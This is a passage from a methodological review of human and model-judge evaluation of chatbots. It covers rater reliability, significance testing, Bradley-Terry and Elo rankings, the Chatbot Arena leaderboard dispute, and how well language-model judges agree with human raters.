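The 18 criteria also overlapped heavily. Müller and colleagues averaged the scores for each dialogue and looked at which criteria rose and fell together. Satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to purchase formed the tightest group. A second group contained user control, adaptability and attentiveness, and a third contained accuracy, response quality, understanding, ease of use, usefulness and transparency. The three groups were closely related. The researchers see a strong halo effect, with raters repeating one overall impression across different criteria.

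This may well be true, but two other explanations also fit the pattern. Some of these qualities really go together, since a person who gets an accurate recommendation has good reason to be satisfied. Each dialogue also had different raters, so a dialogue with generous raters would score higher on everything.

To separate these explanations, researchers could take each dialogue's satisfaction scores from half of its raters and its trust scores from the other half. Then one person's generosity or general impression could not raise both scores. If the correlation fell sharply, even after allowing for the smaller number of raters, much of it had come from individual raters rather than the dialogues.

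Humanness, rapport, interaction adequacy, novelty and explainability fell outside the three groups, and Müller and colleagues recommend keeping such social criteria separate. But these five include the four least reliable criteria, and unreliable scores rarely correlate strongly with anything. If two scores have unrelated errors, the correlation between the scores can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For satisfaction and humanness, that limit is √(0.69 × 0.41) = 0.53, even if the two qualities were identical. Humanness may therefore look distinct partly because the scores are so noisy.

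Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2022), in *FineD-Eval*, found a similar overlap in an older collection of conversations with chatbots. Five people had rated each conversation on ten qualities and overall. All the criteria were positively correlated, from 0.38 to 0.88:

| Pair of criteria | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Topic depth and informativeness | 0.84 |
| Coherence and understanding | 0.83 |
| Likability and informativeness | 0.82 |
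| Likability and flexibility | 0.82 |
| Diversity and topic depth | 0.80 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people generally like knowledgeable chatbots, which would make the link between likability and informativeness real and not a halo effect.

Consistency, inquisitiveness and error recovery each had correlations below 0.75 with every other quality. Raters agreed least about consistency (0.56), so noise may explain its low correlations. But agreement on the other two was above 0.75, which is good evidence that raters can judge some qualities separately from their general impression. Asking questions and recovering from mistakes are both visible behaviours, which fits the finding by Finch and colleagues that raters agree more closely on most behaviour labels than on ratings.

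A study with overlapping criteria has less evidence than it seems to. If a new system scores higher on satisfaction, trust and intention to use, the study may have measured one advantage three times. Müller and colleagues recommend asking a few reliable questions instead, which would also leave money for more raters.

### Better raters or more varied conversations?

*Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (Joko, 2026) compares two collections of ratings that used nearly the same seven criteria. The older, AB-ReDial, grew out of *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), in which crowdworkers rated 40 conversations about films between people. The newer, CRSArena-Eval, covers 467 conversations between people and nine recommendation chatbots. Its 109 raters had to pass a quiz on the criteria, score each reply before the whole dialogue,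 and agree with experts on at least 30% of hidden test questions.

| Krippendorff's alpha | CRSArena-Eval | AB-ReDial |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance (single replies) | 0.612 | 0.526 |
| Interestingness (single replies) | 0.375 | 0.209 |
| Understanding | 0.496 | 0.318 |
| Task completion | 0.482 | 0.346 |
| Efficiency | 0.289 | 0.226 |
| Interest arousal | 0.226 | 0.247 |
| Overall impression | 0.572 | 0.321 |
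| Average | 0.436 | 0.313 |

Joko concludes that the new ratings are of higher quality. The quiz and the tests probably helped, but the conversations also differed. Joko deliberately chose chatbots of varying quality, and raters can more easily agree that a broken chatbot is worse than a good one than agree on how to rank two reasonable conversations between people.

If alpha behaves like single-rater reliability, a roughly 30% larger standard deviation of quality between conversations would raise it from 0.313 to 0.436, with no change in the raters' strictness or noise. That is a modest difference in spread for a collection with nine chatbots. Researchers would have to apply both procedures to the same conversations to find out how much the quiz and tests contributed.

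The first three raters settled 92% of the questions without a tie-break, but much of this agreement could arise by chance. When three people choose at random between three options, at least two of them agree 78% of the time. With only two options, as for efficiency, there is always a majority.

### Close agreement on the wrong quality

*CONVODRIFT* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest agreement in any recent study of conversations. Three people rated 175 conversations in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a short text, such as an email or a tweet. Alpha was 0.946 for fluency and clarity, and 0.964 for coherence between turns.

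The raters applied the criteria in almost the same way, but alpha measures only their agreement with each other, so it can't reveal a mistake they share. Adding more raters who make the same mistake would make the average more reliable but no more valid.

Comparing annotators' ratings with those of users is a better test than comparing them with each other. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), eight people used Alexa to pursue set goals and rated its replies. Three outside annotators then rated the same replies. The annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with each other but 0.76 with the users' ratings. The annotators evidently shared a standard that only partly matched what users felt, although some of the gap may be noise in the users' ratings. When both groups rated the interaction so far instead of the latest reply,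 the correlations fell to 0.26 between annotators and 0.36 with users.

Even a perfect match with users would only validate the ratings as a measure of satisfaction, not of accuracy.

### When an average hides something

Averaging works well when raters are trying to give the same answer and miss it in different directions, but less well when more than one answer is reasonable. Suppose one chatbot makes a lot of jokes, and half its users give it a 5 while the other half give it a 1. A dull chatbot gets a 3 from everyone. Both average 3, and adding raters would only make that average more precise. It wouldn't show the developer that the first chatbot needs a setting to turn off the jokes.

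*Do we need to answer that question?* (2026), a study of which questions matter in a dialogue, treats disagreement as worth studying because it results naturally from people perceiving the same dialogue differently. Researchers who want to study it have to keep the individual ratings and some information about the raters. If people agree much better within groups, such as age groups, than between them, the groups should have separate averages. Each group then needs enough raters, which quickly becomes expensive at 10 to 30 per conversation.

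A majority vote loses even more information than an average, because it discards the minority's answer. This is especially risky for factual errors, because two raters who didn't check a film's release date can outvote one who looked it up and found that the chatbot got it wrong.

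## From individual ratings to a ranking of systems

To rank chatbots, researchers usually average each one's ratings and sort the averages. The order can be wrong if one chatbot got stricter raters than another, or if the averages come from too few conversations.

### Adjusting for strict and generous raters

A standardised score, or z-score, expresses a rating relative to the same rater's other ratings:

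z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rater's scores spread around their mean. In this invented example, two people each rate three chatbots from 0 to 100:

| | Generous rater | z | Strict rater | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 70 | −1 | | |
| Chatbot B | 80 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Chatbot C | 90 | +1 | | |
| Chatbot D | | | 60 | +1 |
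| Chatbot E | | | 20 | −1 |

The generous rater's scores have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, and the strict rater's have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. On the raw scores, A (70) beats D (60). But A got the generous rater's lowest score and D got the strict rater's highest, so standardising reverses their order.

Comparing z-scores from different people is fair only if they rated chatbots of similar overall quality, because a z-score shows only how a chatbot compares with the others that the same person rated. Researchers therefore need to assign chatbots at random and collect several ratings from each person. A z-score can't be calculated for someone who gives only one rating.

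### The same evaluation, run twice

Ji and colleagues used standardised scores to rank ten chatbots, then repeated the evaluation with new conversations. The chatbots were five designs, each with and without a persona. After each live chat, the crowdworker rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting", on a scale from 0 to 100 with labels only at the ends. The overall score was the average of all seven ratings, with those for "robotic" and "repetitive" reversed.

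Each worker talked to six chatbots in random order, one of which the researchers had broken on purpose. The broken chatbot picked replies at random from old conversations and replaced some of their words with words from elsewhere. When one worker asked "How are you?", it answered "I do not have a job. I have broken have a job." The researchers tested whether each worker had rated the broken chatbot significantly lower than the other five, and discarded the ratings of anyone who hadn't. A check that used only a good conversation would miss workers who give everything a high score.

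In the first run, 69.5% of 249 workers passed, and in the second, 56.0% of 248. Pairs of workers who had passed and rated the same chatbots most often had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.7, while the correlations for pairs who had failed were close to random. In a third round, in which the researchers set the topic, 69.0% passed. These are the chatbots' overall standardised scores:

| Chatbot | First run | Second run | Set topics |
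|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-Encoder | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Poly-Encoder | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Bi-Encoder with persona | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Memory network | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Memory network with persona | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Poly-Encoder with persona | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Seq2seq | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.14 |
| Seq2seq with persona | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.27 |
| LSTM with persona | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
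| LSTM | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.24 |

The scores from the first two runs correlated at 0.969, although workers chose their own topics both times. Most of the seven criteria also had correlations above 0.9, but the correlation for "robotic" was only 0.646.

Standardising the scores made little difference. With raw scores, the correlation was still 0.959, and in the first run only the last two chatbots changed places. Random assignment had probably already spread strict and generous workers fairly evenly.

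Assigning topics didn't visibly change the ranking either. The scores from that round correlated at 0.984 with those from the first run, slightly above the correlation between the two identical runs. Personas didn't help, even when the topic came from the chatbot's own persona. In every round, at least four of the five designs scored higher without a persona.

Each run cost no more than $250, but only because workers were paid so little. They received $0.99 for six conversations that took about 40 minutes in total, which is roughly $1.50 an hour. At the $20 an hour that Finch and colleagues paid their experienced raters, the first run would have cost about $3,400.

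### Why the correlation was so high

Two runs are much more likely to correlate highly when the systems differ widely. The same six chatbots took the top six places in both runs, with a clear gap between them and the bottom four, and most of the correlation comes from that gap. Among the top six alone, the correlation falls to 0.82 and the last three are in reverse order.

The expected correlation between two runs depends on how much the systems really differ and how much chance affects each run:

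expected correlation = variance between systems / (variance between systems + chance variance)

The published scores imply a variance of about 0.074 between the systems and 0.0025 from chance, which gives an expected correlation of 0.97. If the systems had differed only a quarter as much, the variance between them would be a sixteenth as large, and the expected correlation would be about 0.65 with the same raters and procedure. The 2022 result is therefore good evidence that the method can separate good chatbots from poor ones, but weaker evidence that it could rank several good ones.

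A more demanding test is whether both runs lead to the same conclusion about each pair of chatbots. Ji and colleagues tested every pair for a significant difference in each run. The conclusions matched for 82% of pairs at the 5% level and 84% at the 10% level. Ten chatbots make 45 pairs, so the conclusions differed for about seven or eight of them.

The researchers also compared the human scores with automatic scores for word overlap. All five correlations were negative:

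| Automatic score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | −0.883 |
| GLEU | −0.816 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.799 |
| BLEU-1 | −0.707 |
| METEOR | −0.321 |

The exact values are uncertain because the ten chatbots were built on only five designs. But a competition that uses such scores to choose which systems people will evaluate, as ConvAI2 did, may eliminate its best entry.

### Testing whether a difference is due to chance

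Two equally good systems will almost never get exactly the same average. The standard error of a difference is the typical amount by which it would vary through chance if researchers repeated the evaluation. For two systems with n₁ and n₂ conversations and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is:

standard error = √(s₁² / n₁ + s₂² / n₂)

As a rule of thumb, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least twice its standard error.

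In the DuConv evaluation, the new generation system scored 1.22 for goal completion and the seq2seq baseline 1.14. The standard deviations are 0.77 and 0.64, calculated from the score distribution that Wu and colleagues published, with the probable misprint corrected. With 100 dialogues per system, the standard error of the difference is √(0.77² / 100 + 0.64² / 100) = 0.10. The difference of 0.08 is about 0.8 standard errors, and two equally good systems would differ by at least that much in more than 40% of such evaluations. The 95% confidence interval runs from an advantage of 0.12 for seq2seq to one of 0.28 for the new system. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.08 would have required more than 1,200 dialogues per system.

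Pairwise comparisons need a different test. Suppose raters prefer one system in 60 of 100 comparisons, with no ties. If the systems were equally good, each comparison would be like a coin toss, and the probability of 60 or more heads in 100 tosses is 2.8%. Including the equal probability of 60 or more tails gives a two-sided p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A result of 61 to 39 would give 0.035. One changed judgment could therefore decide whether a paper reports a significant improvement, so the win rate and its margin of error are more informative than the significance result alone.

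A non-significant result doesn't show that two systems are equal. Even if one system really wins 60% of comparisons, a test with 100 comparisons would give a significant result less than half the time. It would take about 200 comparisons to get a significant result 80% of the time.

### What 100 dialogues can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size. For ratings of two systems, with n independent conversations each, the difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level is about 2.8 × √(2 / n) standard deviations:

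| Conversations per system | Detectable difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.20 |
| 1,600 | 0.10 |

If ratings on a 1-to-5 scale have a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 conversations per system are enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.4 points between systems. Detecting a difference half that size takes four times as many conversations.

Small studies also exaggerate the differences they do find. If the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations, a study with 100 conversations per system has only a 29% chance of detecting it, because the measured difference must reach about 0.28 to be significant. Any significant result in the right direction therefore overstates the true difference by at least 39%, and a team that repeats the study will probably find a smaller difference.

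### Repeated ratings and many criteria

Several ratings of the same dialogue are not worth as much as ratings of separate dialogues. If three people rate each of 100 dialogues, there are 300 ratings but still only 100 dialogues, and a dialogue that went unusually well will raise all three of its ratings. The equivalent number of independent ratings is:

total ratings / (1 + (ratings per dialogue − 1) × correlation between ratings of the same dialogue)

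With a correlation of 0.6, the 300 ratings are equivalent to 300 / (1 + 2 × 0.6) = 136 independent ones. A test that treats all 300 as independent would give a significant difference between two equally good systems about 19% of the time instead of 5%. The simplest remedy is to average the ratings for each dialogue and run the test on the averages.

Answers to different questions about one conversation cause the same problem. The 798 ratings that Ji and colleagues list for one of their chatbots in the first run are seven answers about each of 114 conversations. Participants who hold several conversations also bring their own taste to each. In the study by Finch and colleagues, 46 students held all 400 conversations, so a careful analysis has to account for the student as well as the chatbot.

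Testing many criteria also makes false alarms more likely. DuConv had three systems and six criteria, which allows 18 pairwise comparisons. If all the systems were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 60%. Ratings of different criteria usually overlap, which lowers this figure but doesn't remove the problem. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 18 would need a p-value below 0.0028. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, but it raises the smallest difference detectable with 100 conversations from 0.40 to 0.54 standard deviations. Researchers can avoid much of this loss of sensitivity by choosing one main criterion before they see the results.

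### Ranking many systems from comparisons

With dozens of systems, researchers can't easily collect enough comparisons for every pair. Average win rates are then unfair, because a system can have a high one simply by facing weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, solves this by giving each system a single strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then:

probability that A beats B = a / (a + b)

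Suppose three chatbots have strengths of 9, 6 and 4. The first beats the second 9 / (9 + 6) = 60% of the time, and the second beats the third 6 / (6 + 4) = 60% of the time. The model predicts that the first will beat the third 9 / (9 + 4) = 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two. In practice, the strengths are unknown, so a computer searches for the values that make the recorded results most probable.

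Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. Adding 100 points to every system's rating would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between ratings.

In chess, players' Elo ratings change after every game. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that scores updated this way never settle at the true strengths, but scores calculated from all the results at once do, provided true strengths exist.

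A correct ranking of systems may not exist. If system A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, no order fits all three results. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three systems the same strength and predict a 50% win rate for every pair. A ranking can also combine ratings from users with opposite tastes, and its order then depends on how many of each kind took part.

### Chatbot Arena

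The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a public website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how a visitor types a question, receives answers from two language models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people had submitted more than 10 million of these evaluations by June 2026.

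IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology news site, gives the scores for 16 to 22 November 2026. These are some of the top ten for text:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 |
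| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 |

The 7-point lead of first place over second corresponds to a win rate of 51%. Even the 26 points between first and tenth place correspond to only 54%, so a user who tried both models a few times would be unlikely to notice which ranked higher.

Since November 2025, Arena has published a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose margins of error lie entirely above its own. Claude Fable 5.2's score could be anywhere from 1494 to 1512, and only the top two models' margins lie entirely above that range, so it could rank as high as third. It could also rank tenth or lower.

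This range is cautious, because two scores can differ significantly even when their margins of error overlap. For example, the margins for Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder overlap slightly, but their scores differ by 9 points. If their errors are independent, the margin of error for that difference is √(5² + 6²) = 7.8 points, so the difference is significant.

The order also depends on the task. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked seventh for text but first for building web pages, although on a different setting. It scored 1824 for web pages, but IT之家 warns that scores on different leaderboards are not comparable.

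Another limitation of Arena is that visitors can vote after one answer, so its ranking may miss faults that appear only over several turns of a conversation.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. They examined about two million comparisons involving 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and suspected that Arena was showing them to users too rarely. The researchers acknowledge that this gave them a stake in the outcome.

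Their main objection was to private testing. Companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model anonymously and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, some would score higher by luck. With a margin of error of ±10 points, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 10 points too high on average.

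LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* did not dispute the 27 versions. It estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also objected that the paper's plot showing a gain of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation.

LMArena is probably right that luck alone can't produce 100 points. But an 11-point error matters when scores are close, as in November 2026, when only 10 points separated third place from seventh. If the old votes still count, the error would still be about 5.5 points after another 3,000 votes.

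Besides luck, a company can gain from private testing by learning what voters like and adjusting its model to match. LMArena calls this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. But the model that voters like best may not be better in other ways. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference.

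The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's and OpenAI's models had each taken part in about a fifth of all comparisons, which gave those companies far more user questions to learn from. When the researchers trained a model with more Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this test has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so it doesn't show how human voters would respond. The experiment shows that Arena's data can help a model do well on similar questions, but it doesn't show how much the model's leaderboard score would rise.

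LMArena also rejected a figure of 8.8% for open models' share and gave 40.9% instead. Most of this dispute is about the definition of "open". Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only their weights public, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had disappeared from the comparisons without an announcement, while the official list of retired models had only 47. This can distort the scores because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that old and new comparisons measure the same strengths. If users start asking harder questions after a model is gone, its score still reflects the easier ones.

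### The leaderboard's rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy dated 30 April 2026, meets some of them:

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | No. The company receives the results privately and can withdraw a version during testing |
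| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show models to users more fairly | Partly. Most models have an equal chance, but new and leading ones can appear more often |
| List all retired models | Yes |

Arena also reweights the votes so that frequently shown models don't distort the scores. If a company releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Waiting for new votes reduces the effect of luck but doesn't prevent a company from tuning a model to voters' taste, and Arena still shares conversations from private tests with the companies.

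Arena has also changed which votes it counts. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 it has removed votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. Since May 2026, it has also counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into a comparison partway through. These votes are more relevant to judging dialogue because they take the earlier conversation into account, but they brought two new biases. Voters favoured the model on the left, and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies had an advantage. Arena now estimates both effects within the Bradley-Terry calculation and removes them from the scores.

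Arena has a possible conflict of interest because its customers include companies that it ranks. Constantin reports that Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, from selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Selling to these companies isn't evidence of bias, and anyone can inspect the code behind the rankings. But Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can't fully check the results.

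### Why scores from different papers are not comparable

The same chatbot can get a different score when an evaluation is repeated. In the first run by Ji and colleagues, the Poly-Encoder with a persona averaged a raw score of 39.9 out of 100. In the second, with the same instructions on the same crowdworking platform, it averaged 46.7. A team comparing its own results with an older published score could easily mistake such a difference for progress. The correlation of 0.969 does not rule out such a shift, because it would stay the same if every score rose by 10 points.

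Papers rarely use the same procedure or definitions. Mousavi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Response Generation Models*, point out that papers also often omit the exact questions they asked evaluators, so another team couldn't repeat the evaluation.

Mousavi and colleagues propose a checklist of what to publish, including the definition and wording of each criterion, how the researchers recruited and screened raters, what they paid them, how many people rated each item, and how much the raters agreed. Their own procedure also includes the original human reply among the systems' replies as a point of reference. For whole conversations, researchers can do something similar by including an older chatbot in each new study and reporting how far the new one is ahead of it. The same raters then judge both chatbots on the same days and with the same questions.

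This only works while the older chatbot is still available. Arena requires companies to keep a newly listed model accessible for just 30 days. After that, other researchers may be able to rate saved conversations again, which tests the raters. But they can't collect new conversations to find out how much the result depended on the original ones.

Ji and colleagues collected new conversations, which makes their replication stronger than if they had rated the old ones again. But the same researchers ran both evaluations with the same software and instructions, so an independent team would probably find larger differences than they did.

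## Language models as judges, checked against human raters

Researchers have to recruit and pay raters each time they repeat a human evaluation, so many teams now use a model judge, a language model that scores conversations in place of a human rater. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which automatic scoring runs continuously while people audit a sample of the results or improve the scoring guide. Developers then use the human ratings mainly to check how far they can trust the judge.

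### Checking a judge step by step

Researchers first choose which conversations people will rate. A random sample may include very few from some systems, so taking the same number from each is safer. For *MultiTalk* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, researchers drew 20 from each of five models.

People then rate the sample on the judge's criteria, without seeing its scores. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), three trained raters from outside the project scored whole dialogues using the judge's own instructions. The wording can differ between the human and judge versions, but both must define each criterion in the same way. When Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) used GPT-3.5 to detect nine of the ABC-Eval behaviours in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, they had to rewrite the instructions, and the examples that had helped human raters made the model's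 labels worse.

Next, researchers measure how well the human raters agree with each other and with the judge. The result depends on the statistic, because a judge that scores every conversation one point too high correlates perfectly with people but has a poor kappa. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also passed a test based on Cohen's kappa.

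### Comparing the judge with a person

A judge's agreement with human raters is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict*, people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.801, so a judge with a kappa of 0.6 would have been clearly worse than a person, but on a more subjective question, 0.6 might be better than most people achieve.

Even this comparison can be unfair. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that researchers often compare the judge's ratings with the combined ratings of several people, but compare each person's ratings with those of other individuals, which are noisier. Suppose any two people's ratings correlate at 0.30. A judge that behaved like one more person would correlate at about 0.41 with the average of three people, so it would look better than a human rater even though it was no better.

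The remedy is to hold out one rater at a time. With three raters, researchers compare both the first rater and the judge with the other two, then repeat this for the second and third. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this into a statistical test and recommends at least three raters, because with two the test only shows which of them the judge resembles more. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) applied the test to 120 answers rated by three graduate students. The judge's "winning rate" was 0.67, meaning that it did as well as two of the three students, after a small allowance in its favour.

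A judge's agreement with human raters also depends on who the raters are. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' scores but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' scores.

### What a sample of 50 can establish

*ProactiveEval* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 language models on two tasks. In target planning, the model reads about a user and their situation, chooses a target for the conversation and lists the steps towards it. GPT-4o compares this plan with a reference plan and scores it from 1 to 10. In dialogue guidance, the model receives a target and steps, starts the conversation and has up to six turns to lead a simulated user to the target. Some simulated users are much less agreeable than others. GPT-4o then scores the guidance from 1 to 10 on how gradual, personal,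 clear and natural it was, and on whether its tone was suitable. The scoring guide penalises at least one kind of pushiness, which is giving the user every step at once.

Members of the research team scored a random sample of 50 targets and dialogues. Their agreement with GPT-4o's scores, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.826 for target planning and 0.721 for dialogue guidance.

This is good evidence that GPT-4o applied the guide much as the researchers intended. If weighted kappa behaves like a correlation and the sample contained 50 dialogues, the 95% confidence interval for dialogue guidance runs from about 0.55 to 0.83. Agreement was therefore far above chance, but could range from moderate to very good.

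The sample of 50 dialogues provides little evidence about the ranking because it includes only about two per model, too few to show whether GPT-4o scored one model's style too generously. The top two scores for dialogue guidance were 9.01 for Claude-3.7-Sonnet and 8.98 for a version of Qwen3-235B, so even a tiny bias could have reversed their order. Liu and colleagues also don't report how well people agreed with each other, so we can't tell whether 0.721 is as high as a person would score.

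The check also does not show how the guidance felt to users, because GPT-4o simulated the user as well as judging the dialogues. The human scorers knew the target and, like GPT-4o, judged finished dialogues.

A good result on one task may not carry over to another. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) also used 50 human-annotated samples, and the scores from its strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with human ratings at only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style.

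### Proactive help and several goals at once

The conversations in *ATOD* (Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) are longer and more complicated. A language model wrote the benchmark's 1,000 dialogues, which average 27 turns and 6.5 goals each. A user might book a flight, ask about the weather, and then want a dinner reservation that depends on the arrival time.

The completion score is the number of completed goals divided by the number completed or failed. If the system books the hotel but fails to book the flight, and so can't yet arrange a ride from the airport, the score is 1/2, because the ride is blocked and counts as neither completed nor failed.

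A reply counts as proactive if it refers to a tracked goal that the user's latest message didn't mention, for example by reminding the user about an unfinished booking. A model judge then decides whether the reply is grounded (supported by the conversation) and beneficial (moves an unresolved goal forward without being redundant), and the reply gets credit only if it is both. About 60% of the proactive replies met both criteria.

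One of the researchers checked 2,880 of the judge's decisions, from 100 dialogues:

| Decision | Number checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a goal's status changed | 1,850 | 94.2% |
| Whether one goal depends on another | 650 | 96.8% |
| Whether proactive help was grounded | 190 | 95.3% |
| Whether proactive help was beneficial | 190 | 81.6% |
| All decisions | 2,880 | 94.0% |

The overall agreement of 94.0% mostly reflects how well the judge kept track of goals. Only 13% of the decisions concerned proactivity, and the judge was least reliable on the question that matters most to users. The percentages are also not corrected for chance agreement. If the judge and the researcher each called about 60% of the replies beneficial, they would agree 52% of the time by chance, and 81.6% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.62.

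Two human raters might agree no more closely than that, but the study had only one, so we can't tell. Zhang and colleagues treat the proactivity score as a diagnostic and don't rank methods by it, which seems right. They also scored fixed dialogues, so no real user could say whether a reminder was welcome.

### When the judge and the raters answer different questions

The results were much worse in the 2025 competition to predict human ratings of open-domain dialogues. Students talked to a randomly assigned chatbot for about 15 turns, on topics such as finding an apartment, then filled in a survey (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*). The organisers released 185 rated conversations for development and kept 120, covering six chatbots, for the final test. Entrants could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so the scores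 don't show what the best judges can do.

The baseline was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with simple instructions, and it beat both teams. These are some of the rank correlations with the human ratings:

| Criterion | Baseline | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-repetition | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Overall quality | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Curiosity | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Relevance | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
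| Trust | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Proactivity | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Skill | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Official average, all ten criteria | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Even the averages overstate how well the judges agreed with people. The organisers ignored minus signs, in case a team had reversed a scale, so a judge that ranked conversations in the opposite order to people also raised its average. With the signs kept, the baseline's average falls from 0.17 to 0.12.

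The judges may have failed on proactivity partly because they were given a different definition from the human raters. The human raters judged whether replies "actively and appropriately move the conversation along different topics". The baseline's instructions included the question "Does the chatbot anticipate user needs?" The first team, Elizabeth and colleagues, also told their judge to look for whether the chatbot anticipated the user's needs. A chatbot that foresees a problem without changing the subject would score well with these judges and poorly with people.

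The human ratings were noisy too, with only one rater per conversation. If they were as reliable as the single ratings of satisfaction in the film study (0.30), even a perfect judge would correlate with them at only about √0.30 = 0.55. The baseline's 0.38 for overall quality looks better against that limit, but noise can't explain the results near zero.

Judges trained on human ratings can also fail on new data. The proactivity scores from one of Elizabeth and colleagues' models had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings on conversations set aside for checking, but only 0.08 on the final test, which used different chatbots and rating scales.

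### Where people agree, judges do better

For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers to produce 800 everyday conversations, such as a customer cancelling a subscription. Language models then wrote alternatives to individual turns. Five people compared each alternative with the writer's version for content and style, and judged whether the alternative was reasonable. Their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.33.

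The researchers grouped the ratings by how many of the five people gave the same score, and measured how often a model judge matched the most common one:

| People who agreed | Judge on a five-point scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.34 | 0.755 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All 5 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Clear cases are easier for both people and models to score. The most common score is also a more reliable target when all five people chose it, since a new group of five would probably choose it again. When only two of the five agree, the most common score could easily be different with another group, so the judge could be marked wrong because of who happened to do the rating.

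All five people agreed on only about a quarter of the items. A team that checked its judge on those alone would report 0.93 and greatly overestimate the judge's agreement with people on the rest. The ratings also cover single turns, so they don't show how well a judge handles a contradiction between the second turn and the tenth.

### Right about dialogues, wrong about systems

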